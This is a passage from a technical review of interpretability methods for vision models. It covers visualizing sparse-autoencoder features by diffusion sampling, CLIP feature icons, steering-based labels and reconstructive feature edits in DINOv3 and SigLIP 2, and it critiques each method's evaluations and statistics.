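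Their dictionary is a transcoder, which here means a TopK SAE with a convolutional encoder, so it can compute a feature from a small neighborhood of positions instead of just one. They trained it on a million ImageNet images with $k = 64$, until it explained 85% of the variance in the activations.

The feature's values at all positions have to become one number. If $A_t$ is the value at position $t$, the score is

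$$s = 0.3\, \max_t A_t + 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{256}\sum_t \max(A_t, 0)$$

A value of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere gives a score of 3.03, while a value of 10 everywhere gives 10. The score is therefore higher for images that show the feature in many places, although Zhou and colleagues report that using it produces fewer repetitive textures.

They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model until the generated images activate the unit. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four top-activating photographs. The results for 100 features were:

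| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 96 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic ratings of image quality that don't take the feature into account. Higher scores are better on both. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, EnergyDPS still scored 0.48 on QualiCLIP and 6.74 on NRQM, better than MACO on both. A model trained only on faces is poorly suited to drawing a tennis ball or a wing, so good scores are little evidence of how well an image shows the feature.

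They also tried *DEXTER* (2025), which searches for a prompt made of actual words. On one feature, its best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Many features may have no short description that a text-to-image model can turn into the right image.

In a blinded study, four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images for each of the 100 features. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly they could see it, from 1 to 4. The reported human averages are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The paper's figures for the individual raters give slightly different averages (2.88, 1.79 and 2.02), but all six raters scored EnergyDPS highest. The margin varied widely. One person's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02.

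The baseline may not have been MACO. The paper expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a method that changes pixels directly, whereas Fel and colleagues' method changes only phases. If the paper's description is accurate, EnergyDPS beat a weaker method than MACO. The experiments did not include VITAL.

### 100 neurons and 100 features

For the pilot, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 neurons and 100 SAE features at random and made four images of each with EnergyDPS. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, was the only rater. It received each set as a two-by-two grid, with instructions to name the most salient shared concept and rate how clearly the images supported it:

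- 1 means that no shared concept is visible, or that the images are too unclear.
- 2 means a weak or vague hint of one.
- 3 means that the concept is reasonably visible.
- 4 means that it is very clear.

The success rate is the share of units that scored above 2.5. Since the prompt allowed only whole numbers, this means a 3 or a 4.

| Unit | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
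| SAE features | 2.90 | 74% |

The paper gives no error bars, but the difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of units. With 100 independent units in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 34 to 58 percentage points.

The gap of 46 points looks larger than the gap of 0.66 in the mean score because many neurons fell just short of success. Of the 72 neurons that scored 1 or 2, at least 40 must have scored 2 for the mean to reach 2.24. Much of the result therefore depends on how GPT-5.4 separates a vague hint from a reasonably visible concept.

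Zhou and colleagues describe the neurons' image sets as mixtures of textures, object fragments and other cues, and take this as a sign of superposition. They also show the four photographs that most strongly activate one neuron, and these have unrelated subjects. This example doesn't depend on the sampler, but it covers only one neuron.

### Other explanations for the gap

The neurons may have received weaker guidance than the SAE features, because the push in each step is proportional to the gradient of the activation, which depends on the unit's scale. If a neuron reached 1.6 on its top-activating photographs and a feature reached 16, the neuron's images would get only about a tenth of the push with the same $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues report activations for SAE features but not for the neurons in the pilot.

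When guidance is weak, the diffusion model determines more of the image. For one SAE feature, Zhou and colleagues used a standard distance between sets of images to compare guided samples with unguided ones. The distance was 30 at an average activation of 6 and 65 at 16. Four weakly guided images may have little in common even if the neuron is perfectly monosemantic, because the diffusion model fills each with different content. Dividing each unit's activation by its value on the photographs that activate it most would put neurons and features on the same scale.

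The choice of units may also have favored the features. The paper describes the features in its comparison of methods as random but "high-activation". Their mean GPT score, 2.90, is the same as that of the pilot's features, so they may be the same features. If so, a fair comparison would have needed neurons selected in a similar way.

The neurons are also a fairly weak baseline. In a ConvNeXt, 768 is the width of the running sum between blocks, while the hidden layer inside each block is wider. Elhage and colleagues' argument about a transformer's residual stream suggests that single coordinates of such a sum need not correspond to features. The argument is weaker here because a ConvNeXt filters each channel separately in every block, which gives the coordinates some special status. The transcoder may have another advantage because its convolution can combine evidence from neighboring positions.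 Adding neurons from the hidden layer and random directions to the comparison would help show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

The scorer, GPT-5.4, saw only the images and could not check whether the concept it named activates the unit. Four pictures of dogs would get a high score even if they showed dogs only because the diffusion model often draws them. The prompt also told GPT-5.4 that the four images were related. Having it rate sets of unguided images would show how often it finds a shared concept when no unit is involved. GPT-5.4's mean score for SAE features was close to the human average, but no person rated the neurons' images.

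In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered the sampler toward both an SAE feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark. As they increased the weight of the prompt, the content of the images changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Much of the content in a coherent set of images with the right activation can therefore come from something other than the feature.

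The diffusion prior could also make polysemantic neurons look as if they respond to only one thing. A model trained on photographs will rarely generate a cat's face on the front of a car, even if that combination activates a neuron most. It is more likely to generate one or the other, so a single image hides the neuron's second meaning. Sampling four images can still reveal it if the sampler reaches both meanings.

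There is some reason to doubt that it does. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, used DPS to restore photographs that had been shrunk eightfold. Across 50 restorations, the standard deviation of each pixel averaged 0.045, compared with 0.394 for StableSR, a model trained for this task. The 0.394 may be a copying error, because the paper prints the same number for an unrelated quantity, but the example images also show less variety for DPS. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPS behaves more like a search for the most probable image than like sampling. A small photograph determines much more of the final picture than a feature's activation does, so EnergyDPS should produce more variety than DPS does in restoration. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the variety within their sets, so it is unknown how much more.

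Even when both meanings appear, their proportions may be wrong. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, tested DPS on simple distributions for which they could calculate the correct answer. Depending on its step size, DPS gave the measurement too much or too little weight relative to the prior. It could also produce samples that fit the prior but not the measurement, or the reverse. A prior with several separate peaks was enough to cause these errors, and the distribution of natural images surely has several. So if three of four images show cats and one shows a car, that is poor evidence that the neuron favors cats.

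Too little variety among the images would make neurons look more coherent, so it can't explain why they scored lower than SAE features. But some of the 28 neurons that passed may have a second meaning that doesn't appear in their four images. In the example with cats and cars, even a perfect sampler leaves out one of the two in 82% of four-image sets at $\beta = 3$.

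## CLIP features drawn by a diffusion model, and labels made from the drawings

EnergyDPS runs every intermediate image through the encoder to measure how strongly it activates the feature. CLIP allows a method that needs less computation, because some image generators take a CLIP image embedding, the final vector for a whole image, as input. One can change a single dictionary feature in an embedding and use such a generator to produce an image from the result, without any optimization.

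Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, introduced this kind of generator, a diffusion model that learns to turn CLIP embeddings back into images, and called it unCLIP. An embedding leaves out many details, so the generator can draw many different images from the same embedding. The content these images share probably comes from the embedding, while the details that vary come from the generator. *Kandinsky* (2023) describes a later model of this type, which combines the image embedding with embeddings of a text prompt.

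### Editing one feature

Suppose an SAE encodes an embedding $h$ as the code $z$ and rebuilds it as $\hat h$, with an error $e = h - \hat h$. To raise feature $k$, one replaces $z_k$ with a larger value $v$, decodes the new code $z'$ and adds the error back:

$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}\, z' + b_{\text{dec}} + e = h + (v - z_k)\, d_k$$

Adding the error back preserves what the SAE failed to capture. The right-hand side shows that the edit moves the embedding only along the decoder direction $d_k$, and that the encoder row affects only the size of the step.

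An optimized image shows an input that activates the feature's encoder row, while a drawing made from an edited embedding shows how the decoder direction changes the generator's output, so the two pictures can differ even if both methods work perfectly. In the two-dimensional example, the image optimized for the curve feature also contained stripes, but a generator given more of the curve's decoder direction would draw a stronger curve without stripes. Like optimization, drawing from an edited embedding produces a picture even for a dead feature.

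The generator may also leave out information that matters for other uses of the embedding, such as classification. Ramesh and colleagues gave CLIP a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP compared the photograph with three labels and assigned 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet the images drawn from the same embedding usually showed apples and never iPods. A person who saw only the drawings would not have guessed that the embedding was closer to the text "iPod" than to "Granny Smith".

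### The first feature icons

The first use of this method on SAE features seems to date from June 2024. The SAE had 163,840 features and was trained on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images. About 58,000 features (35%) were alive, and the SAE explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings. Without the error term, the drawings lost some aesthetic quality.

Each feature was applied to the same template image to make features easy to compare, and Kandinsky 2.2 drew the result. These drawings, called feature icons, include ones for being held, for the American robin and for there being three of something. One person rated 200 randomly chosen icons and judged that 88% clearly showed the edit. This is a high share for a random sample, but a stricter test would have people match icons to the top-activating photographs of several features.

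Each icon was drawn with the feature set to 7.5 times its highest activation on any photograph in the dataset. Suppose the template's embedding has length 1 and is at right angles to the decoder direction, and that the feature's highest activation in the dataset adds a vector of length 0.3. The edited embedding then has a cosine similarity with the decoder direction of 0.29 at that activation and 0.91 at 7.5 times that level. An icon therefore shows the direction almost in isolation.

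Such a strong edit may also give the generator inputs outside the range of its training data. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, edited concepts in the features of image classifiers and drew the results with a diffusion model. Reducing a concept to a quarter of its strength worked better than increasing it, and they suspect that the increased values exceeded those in the training data. They drew each edited image and its unedited counterpart from the same random seed, so that any difference came from the edit.

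Some features left the template almost unchanged even at 7.5 times their highest activation. Many of these represented text or fine compression artifacts. The generator may be unable to draw what these features represent, so an unchanged icon doesn't show that a feature is meaningless. Ramesh and colleagues found that unCLIP has trouble drawing readable text, possibly because CLIP's embedding doesn't record spelling precisely. By contrast, MACO produced images with visible print for the SigLIP features that respond to text.

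A follow-up experiment trained SAEs on 5 million embeddings from LAION-2B, a more varied collection of images from the internet. The chosen SAE had 81,920 features, of which about 60,600 were alive and about 60 were active per image. It explained only 65% of the variance. It was chosen from the training runs by looking at samples of icons, because there was no good measure of interpretability. This is a reasonable way to choose an SAE for editing images, but it favors SAEs whose decoder directions suit the generator, so clear icons from the chosen SAE are weaker evidence that SAE features are interpretable in general.

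The follow-up also changed how the icons were made, setting each feature to a fixed value, usually between 20 and 150, and reducing the template's own features to a fifth of their strength so that they would interfere less. The best values differed for another generator, Stable Cascade. A fixed value exaggerates some features more than others. If one feature never exceeds 2 in photographs and another reaches 20, a value of 60 is 30 times the first feature's maximum but only three times the second's.

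Several active features often represent nearly the same thing, such as a cat, so the follow-up grouped an image's active features by the similarity of their directions and edited each group as a unit. This gives a user fewer and more useful controls, but a group's icon doesn't show what each feature in it contributes.

### Comparing drawings with photographs

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the human rating with automatic scores. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on CLIP. They set one feature at a time to 50, starting from a plain white image, and an unCLIP generator drew the result. They used DINOv2 to measure how similar the drawing was to the 16 photographs that activate the feature most, and they call the average similarity the feature's steerability.

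They also tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it the edited white image and asked it to name in one word what the image showed. Here, steerability is the similarity in meaning between this word and the feature's label.

The labels come from CLIP-Dissect, which chooses them from a fixed list of concepts. It uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits each image in a large set. It then labels each feature with the concept whose scores best match the feature's activations on the same images. Kulkarni and colleagues use the quality of this match as the feature's interpretability score.

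They call a score high if it is above the average for all features. Their counts make it possible to check whether features with a high interpretability score are also more steerable:

| Model that receives the edit | Highly steerable, among features with high interpretability | Highly steerable, among features with low interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 49% | 41% |
| unCLIP generator | 45% | 58% |

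The relationship is weakly positive for LLaVA but negative for the generator, so a feature with a clear label was somewhat less likely to produce a generator drawing that resembles its photographs. This may be because the concept list has no words for many visual patterns that the generator can draw. Whatever the reason, a good drawing is not a sign that the feature has a good label.

How well a feature can be steered also depends on the model that receives the edit. In an appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues compare 1,329 concepts that they had trained into the dictionaries for both LLaVA and the generator. The correlation between a concept's steerability in the two models was only 0.06. The models also use different versions of CLIP and read different layers, which could contribute to the low correlation.

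The appendix also compares SAE features with CLIP's neurons by their steerability in LLaVA. The features averaged 0.232 and the neurons 0.173, and about 73% of the features scored above the neurons' average. This favors SAE features, but it concerns words rather than pictures. A fair comparison would also have to push neurons and features equally far beyond their normal range.

Kulkarni and colleagues report that editing SAE features often produced noisy images, which seems to conflict with the 88% of clear icons in the 2024 experiment. The 2024 experiment started from a template with recognizable content and kept the reconstruction error. In one version of their test, Kulkarni and colleagues started from a white image, which gives the generator much less content to use, and in another they set all other features to zero. The SAEs and generators also differed, so it isn't clear which difference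 matters most.

The remedy was to keep the 30,000 features with the best combined scores and add new ones, each trained to represent a named concept. The new features gave clearer drawings, but the average similarity to the photographs rose only from 0.654 to 0.664. Training a feature to represent a concept doesn't guarantee that it will have the expected effect. One feature trained to represent "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer".

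### Writing labels from icons and steered models

The 2024 icons were meant to test labels. Someone would guess a feature's meaning from its top-activating photographs, then edit the feature and see whether the drawing fitted the guess. The experiment also used the icons to write labels. Google's Gemini model proposed each label from the icon, the template and some of the top-activating photographs. A human reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great.

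The icons reportedly helped with otherwise ambiguous features, but the experiment gives no success rate for labels written without them. If 12% of icons are unclear and 37% of labels are poor, at least 25% of features have a clear icon and a poor label, which suggests that drawing was often not the main difficulty.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) labels features without drawings. The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which each combine a vision encoder with a language model. They then gave each model a white image, added a feature's decoder direction to every patch vector in a middle layer of the encoder, and asked the language model to describe the image in one sentence, which they used as the label. This method, called steering, needs no photographs to write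 a label, though the researchers used 500 features to choose the steering strength.

For comparison, the language model also wrote labels from the five photographs that activate each feature most, with a heatmap marking the active patches. A third method combines the two by adding the decoder direction while the model processes these photographs.

To test a label, Ferrando and colleagues generated images from it with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, and measured how strongly these images activated the feature. The score is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random ImageNet test photograph does, so 0.5 corresponds to chance:

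| What the language model received | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| White image with steering | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top-activating photographs | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top-activating photographs with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Photographs are thus more useful than steering alone, but steering adds information that the photographs don't provide. In a test with 1,000 Gemma features, steering scored 0.691, compared with 0.439 for random directions of the same length and 0.448 for directions taken from other features. The labels came from the decoder direction, while the test measured activation through the SAE's encoder. The result therefore shows that a direction's effects are related to what activates the feature, although the relationship is far from exact.

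Labels written from photographs tended to score better when they were similar in meaning to the labels from steering. One could therefore accept a label when the two methods give similar labels, and have a person review the other features.

Ferrando and colleagues argue that steering avoids a bias in labels written from photographs. For one feature, the photographs led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of dense branches with small berries. They examined the 300 features where the two methods' labels differed most in how well they matched the active patches. For Gemma, 125 of the labels from photographs with heatmaps described an animal where the label from steering described a background. Hiding the inactive patches instead of adding a heatmap reduced this number to 23.

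The researchers chose these 300 features for the disagreement, so they are not typical. The test also counts a label as better if it describes the patches where the feature is active. As with the birds in the brown grass, the label "bird" may not describe those patches even though it names part of what activates the feature.

The language model can also describe things that aren't in the image. Gemma 3 27B, the largest version and the one that wrote the labels, described a stylized bird in flight when it received the white image without any edit. The two smaller versions correctly described a white image. A label from steering that mentions a bird should therefore be compared with the model's description of the unedited image.

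Text labels make a dictionary searchable. Thasarathan and colleagues had found features for depth and perspective that seemed to be active only in DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched their own labels for these concepts and found apparent counterparts in Gemma's encoder, a version of SigLIP. These are isolated examples, but they suggest that a feature missing from one shared dictionary may still exist in the model.

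### What an independent check needs

A label written from an icon can't be tested with the same icon. Suppose a feature's icon shows a red barn and someone labels the feature "red barn". The icon will match the label even if the feature's direction is random, as long as the generator draws something recognizable. Drawing a second icon with a different random seed only tests whether the generator draws a barn again.

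A label made from photographs alone can be tested against the icon, because the two may not match. Kulkarni and colleagues keep the two sources separate in this way when they compare LLaVA's answer with a label based on photographs. Once Gemini has seen both the photographs and the icon, neither is an independent check on its label.

Even an independent icon shows only what the decoder direction causes. Checking whether the label also describes what activates the feature requires running images through CLIP and the SAE's encoder. The icon is a convenient first image to try, and if it doesn't activate the feature, it is poor evidence of what does.

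An icon may fail when it is run back through the model. Neukirch and colleagues ran their generated images back through the classifiers whose features they had used. When the generator received only one averaged vector per photograph, the classifier's top prediction matched the one for the original photograph in 18% to 23% of cases. With the full grid of features, the match rose to between 63% and 81%. A close match in CLIP's embedding space also doesn't guarantee a readable picture. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) compares images with the target CLIP vector during generation and keeps the closest. Its images were closer to the target than the nearest real image, but a gray fox, for example, was still unrecognizable.

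An icon that activates the feature still doesn't show which part of the picture is responsible. Suppose the icon shows three dogs and the proposed label is "three of something". New images that vary the number and the object separately can distinguish this label from two others:

| New image | "Three of something" | "Dog" | "Group of dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| three dogs | active | active | active |
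| one dog | inactive | active | inactive |
| three cups | active | inactive | inactive |
| one cup | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The label has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, and each row needs many images with different backgrounds.

The check also has to include images that activate the feature but don't fit the label. The score Ferrando and colleagues use can't detect a label that is too narrow. Suppose a feature responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and 10% of the test photographs show a dog. Images generated from the label "beagle" activate the feature more strongly than 90% of the photographs do and tie with the other 10%, which gives a score of 0.95. The correct label, "dog", gets the same score. Photographs of other breeds would reveal the mistake, because they activate the feature but don't show a beagle.

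If the matching test images are generated and the others are photographs, a feature that responds to traces of image generation could also get a high score for almost any label. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) found that CLIP embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings largely separate along their main directions of variation, even though nobody had trained the model to tell them apart. In controls by Ferrando and colleagues, generated images with unrelated labels scored slightly below chance on average, which suggests that the problem is not general, though it could still affect single features. Generating the non-matching images with the same model or using photographs for both groups would remove the difference.

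## Editing a feature and reconstructing the photograph in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

The CLIP feature icons come from a single vector for the whole image, which leaves the picture's layout largely undetermined. Patch tokens preserve the layout, and a suitable decoder can turn them back into a picture that closely follows the original photograph. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) use such a decoder to show a dictionary feature as a change to a real photograph. They reconstruct the photograph once with the feature weakened and once with it strengthened, and compare the two. They call this reconstructive SAE intervention (RecSAEI).

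The method is useful for distinguishing features that are active in the same places. For example, one feature may represent whether a bird's plumage has a certain pattern, and another how dense the pattern is. Their top-activating images and heatmaps can look nearly identical, but editing the first feature should make the pattern appear or fade, while editing the second should make it denser or sparser.

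### Turning patch tokens back into a picture

The decoder is part of a representation autoencoder, a design that *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced for image generation. It keeps a trained vision encoder fixed and trains a second vision transformer to rebuild the pixels from the patch tokens. The training loss combines the difference in pixel values between the original and the reconstruction, the difference between another network's representations of the two images, and an adversarial loss, which is high when a further network can distinguish the reconstruction from a photograph.

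This decoder produces its picture in one pass without random noise, unlike a diffusion model. The same tokens always give the same picture, so any difference between two reconstructions comes from the tokens.

For the large versions of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, Gu and colleagues use decoders from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Both encoders turn an image 256 pixels wide into 256 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each.

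### Changing one feature

The SAEs have 16,384 features and work on the patch tokens that enter the encoder's last layer. Let $z_{p,k}$ be the activation of feature $k$ at patch $p$, and $d_k$ its decoder direction, for which Gu and colleagues write $w_k$. The edit multiplies the activation by $\gamma$ and adds only the resulting change to the original token:

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, d_k$$

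The token stays the same when $\gamma = 1$, the feature's contribution disappears when $\gamma = 0$, and the feature's contribution doubles when $\gamma = 2$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an image with a curve and fur has the vector (1.6, 0), and the curve feature has the value 1 and the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives (0.8, −0.6), the vector for fur alone.

As with the CLIP embeddings, the edit keeps the original vector instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction. A picture decoded from the reconstruction would show the SAE's error as well as the effect of the feature.

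The edit covers only the patches where the feature is most active. Gu and colleagues rank the patches by activation and take the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the total, with a minimum of four patches. If a feature has the values 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 at five patches and zero elsewhere, the first three make up 85% of the total, and a fourth is added to reach the minimum. The tokens then pass through the last layer, where attention can carry some of the change to other patches, before the decoder turns them into an image.

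### Tracing a class token feature back to patches

The decoder receives no class token, so editing a class token feature at the end of the encoder would leave the picture unchanged. Gu and colleagues instead edit the patch tokens that influence the feature. For a class token feature with activation $y_c$, they proceed in four steps:

1. They compute the gradient $g_p = \nabla_{h_p} y_c$ for each patch, which is the direction in which a small change to the token raises the feature fastest. They keep the patches that account for 80% of the total length of these gradients.
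2. For each patch feature $k$, they compute the sensitivity $q_{p,k} = g_p \cdot d_k$. This is the rate at which the class token feature rises when the token moves along $d_k$.
3. They rank the patch features by $\sum_p |z_{p,k}\, q_{p,k}|$ and keep the top $K$. A high rank requires a feature to be both active in the image and influential.
4. They move each selected patch along $v_p = \sum_k q_{p,k}\, d_k$, where the sum covers the $K$ features, and scale the changes to a chosen total length.

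Activation matters in the third step because, when the patch features were ranked by sensitivity alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the selected patches.

A simpler method, which Gu and colleagues call dense steering, skips the second and third steps and moves the tokens along the gradient itself. They compared the two methods on 128 class token features of DINOv3, with five bird photographs for each. They measured the change in the target feature inside the encoder, then decoded the edited tokens into a picture, ran it through the encoder and measured the change again. In the table, strength is the length of the edit as a fraction of the length of all patch tokens together.

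| Strength | Direction of the edit | Change inside the encoder | Change after decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.01 | 256 patch features | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.03 | gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 0.03 | 256 patch features | 99.8 | 33.9 |

At the higher strength, the gradient edit greatly raises the feature inside the encoder, but the picture collapses and activates the feature less than the unedited reconstruction does. The last layer amplifies the gradient edit from a length of 422 to about 16,000, and the sparse edit only to about 1,600. The gradient edit resembles the speckle that plain gradient ascent produces in pixels. Limiting the edit to patch features that are already active seems to act like an image prior, although even then only a third of the effect remains after decoding.

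The gradient has the stronger effect at the lower strength, but it also changes the picture over a hundred times as much in squared pixel error. When Gu and colleagues matched the two methods by their effect on the target, sparse steering with more than 32 patch features changed other class token features less than the gradient did.

The ranking also shows what a class token feature depends on. For the bird features examined in detail, the top patch feature was more active on the background than on the bird. Other patch features responded to color or shape. In a check of the ranking, editing the top-ranked patch features of each class token feature changed it by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for editing randomly chosen active ones. The top-ranked features are also more active, so their edits were about four times as large, but the effect per unit of change was still roughly eight to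 ten times as strong.

### Predicting which photograph activates a feature more

Gu and colleagues tested an explanation by whether it helped predict a feature's activation on new photographs. They used two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each collection and encoder, they excluded patch features that were dead, very frequently active or often active on the background, and randomly chose 1,000 of the rest. They then selected five pairs of photographs per feature.

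The encoder's vectors for the two photographs in a pair are more similar than those for 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation in one photograph is less than 15% of its activation in the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra received the explanation and the pair and had to choose the photograph with the higher activation. Guessing would be right half the time.

Using similar pairs makes the test harder, because a label such as "bird" does not help in choosing between two similar birds. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) proposes another prediction test, in which a language model uses a text explanation and captions of the patches to predict how active a feature is at each patch. The label "bird" could do well on that test, because half of the test images are top-activating images and the other half are random.

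The explanations contained up to three kinds of images. Top images are photographs with high activations, and bottom images are photographs with low ones. The edits are reconstructions of the top images with the feature reduced and increased. For comparison, GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote a one-sentence text label from the top images. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Photographs | Encoder | Text label | Top | Top and edits | Top and bottom | All three |
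|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds | SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB | DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB | SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars | DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars | SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
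| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding edits to the top images raised accuracy in seven of the eight rows, by 0.8 points on average over all eight. Adding bottom images instead raised it by 5.0 points. Once the model had both top and bottom images, the edits added another 1.0 point. Bottom images take much less compute to find because they require no decoder.

A gain of a point or two in a single row could be due to chance. With 5,000 pairs per row, the 95% margin of error for a difference would be about 1.8 points if answers in the two conditions were independent. The true margin may be smaller because both conditions use the same pairs, or larger because five pairs share each feature. But the edits helped in all six rows for birds and cars, with and without bottom images, so a small real gain is likely.

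Part of the gain may come from the heatmaps. The published instructions mention heatmaps when the model receives all three kinds of images, but not when it receives only top and bottom images. If the heatmaps were missing in the second case, the two conditions differ in both the heatmaps and the edited images. Presentation can affect accuracy more than the edits do. In a smaller experiment with top images alone, replacing the heatmap with an outline around the active patches lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 67.0%.

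The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model is given no explanation. The tested features are mostly active on the main object, so the model might score above 50% by choosing the photograph that shows the object more clearly. This makes it hard to judge how much a text label with 59% accuracy explains.

### When the edits help

On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding edits to the top images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the right photograph easier to identify. The text label alone reached 74.1%, nearly the same as the top images, so many of these features can be put into words. This explains why the edits added little information, but not why they lowered accuracy.

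One possible reason is that the instruction asked the model to find a property that fits both the heatmap and the edit. If a feature represents a whole object, such as a teapot, but strengthening it only makes the teapot shinier, the model might look for shiny surfaces and choose the wrong photograph. Another possible reason is that the SAE for DINOv3 on ImageNet had a larger reconstruction error than the three for birds and cars. With SigLIP 2, the edits slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet, so the photographs alone can't be the cause.

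The edits seem to help most when several properties occur together in the photographs and the edit changes only one of them. In one example from NABirds, the top and bottom images suggest a feature for pale tail feathers, but the feature could also depend on the tail's pose or prominence, or on whether the bird is flying. Strengthening the feature turns the tail white and leaves the pose unchanged.

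A text label can lose this advantage. In an experiment with 200 features, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra write labels from the different kinds of images, then tested the labels without the images. Edits raised the accuracy of labels based on top images from 62.9% to 64.7%. When bottom images were also available, edits made almost no difference (67.3% without them and 67.1% with them). When the model had the images during the test, edits raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. A one-sentence label may be too short to include the information that edits add.

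### An edit compared with a search

Activation maximization searches all possible images. Its result has no counterpart that differs in only one respect, so a viewer can't easily tell which parts matter most or which come from the image prior. An edit provides that counterpart, because the two reconstructions use the same photograph, decoder and selected patches and differ only in $\gamma$. A viewer can therefore ignore everything that looks the same in both.

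The disadvantage is that the edited images stay close to the dataset. Where a feature is inactive, $z_{p,k}$ is zero and the formula changes nothing, so the starting photograph must already activate the feature. In the earlier example, editing photographs of curves would therefore miss the feature's preference for striped curves.

Like the CLIP icons, an edited photograph shows the effect of the decoder direction, so strengthening a feature may not raise its activation when the edited photograph is encoded again. Gu and colleagues found that the activation moved in the intended direction after decoding and re-encoding in 64.4% of edits of patch features and 87.0% of edits of class token features. An edit that leaves the activation unchanged counts as a failure, so the chance level is not exactly 50%. More than a third of the edits of patch features failed this check, and discarding those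 pictures before showing them to anyone might increase the gains in the prediction test.

### What the decoder contributes

Judging by their names, the decoders use only the encoder's last layer, which has lost much of the fine detail. Singh and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.9 decibels for such a decoder, or a typical error of 11% of the pixel range. A decoder that receives the sum of 23 layers reaches 27.0 decibels, or an error of about 4%. The sharper decoder would be less suitable here because most of the layers in the sum come before the edit and would still encode the original photograph.

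The decoder has to fill in the missing detail, and the adversarial loss rewards detail that looks real. If an edit makes a token slightly more like those of white-tailed birds, the decoder may draw the feathers that usually go with a white tail, even if the feature represents only the color. Comparing two reconstructions cancels the errors they share, but not this kind of error, because it depends on the edit.

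As with the CLIP icons, strong edits can give the decoder inputs unlike its training data. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in image generation, where a diffusion model produces slightly inaccurate tokens. They added noise to the tokens while training the decoder, which made generated images more realistic but reconstructions of real photographs slightly worse, because the noise removes fine detail.

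Two controls would help separate the feature's contribution from the decoder's. The first is to edit the same patches by the same amount along random directions, to see which changes appear regardless of the feature. The second is to train another decoder from a different random seed and trust only the changes that both decoders produce. The prediction test included neither control, so part of the small gain may come merely from seeing the photographs altered.

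### Optimized images in a prediction test

Researchers have tested optimized images for neurons in a similar way. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two photographs activates a channel of InceptionV1 more. People chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing optimized images and 92% after seeing photographs. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation and did not have to look alike, so the 82% cannot be compared with the accuracies for pairs of similar images.

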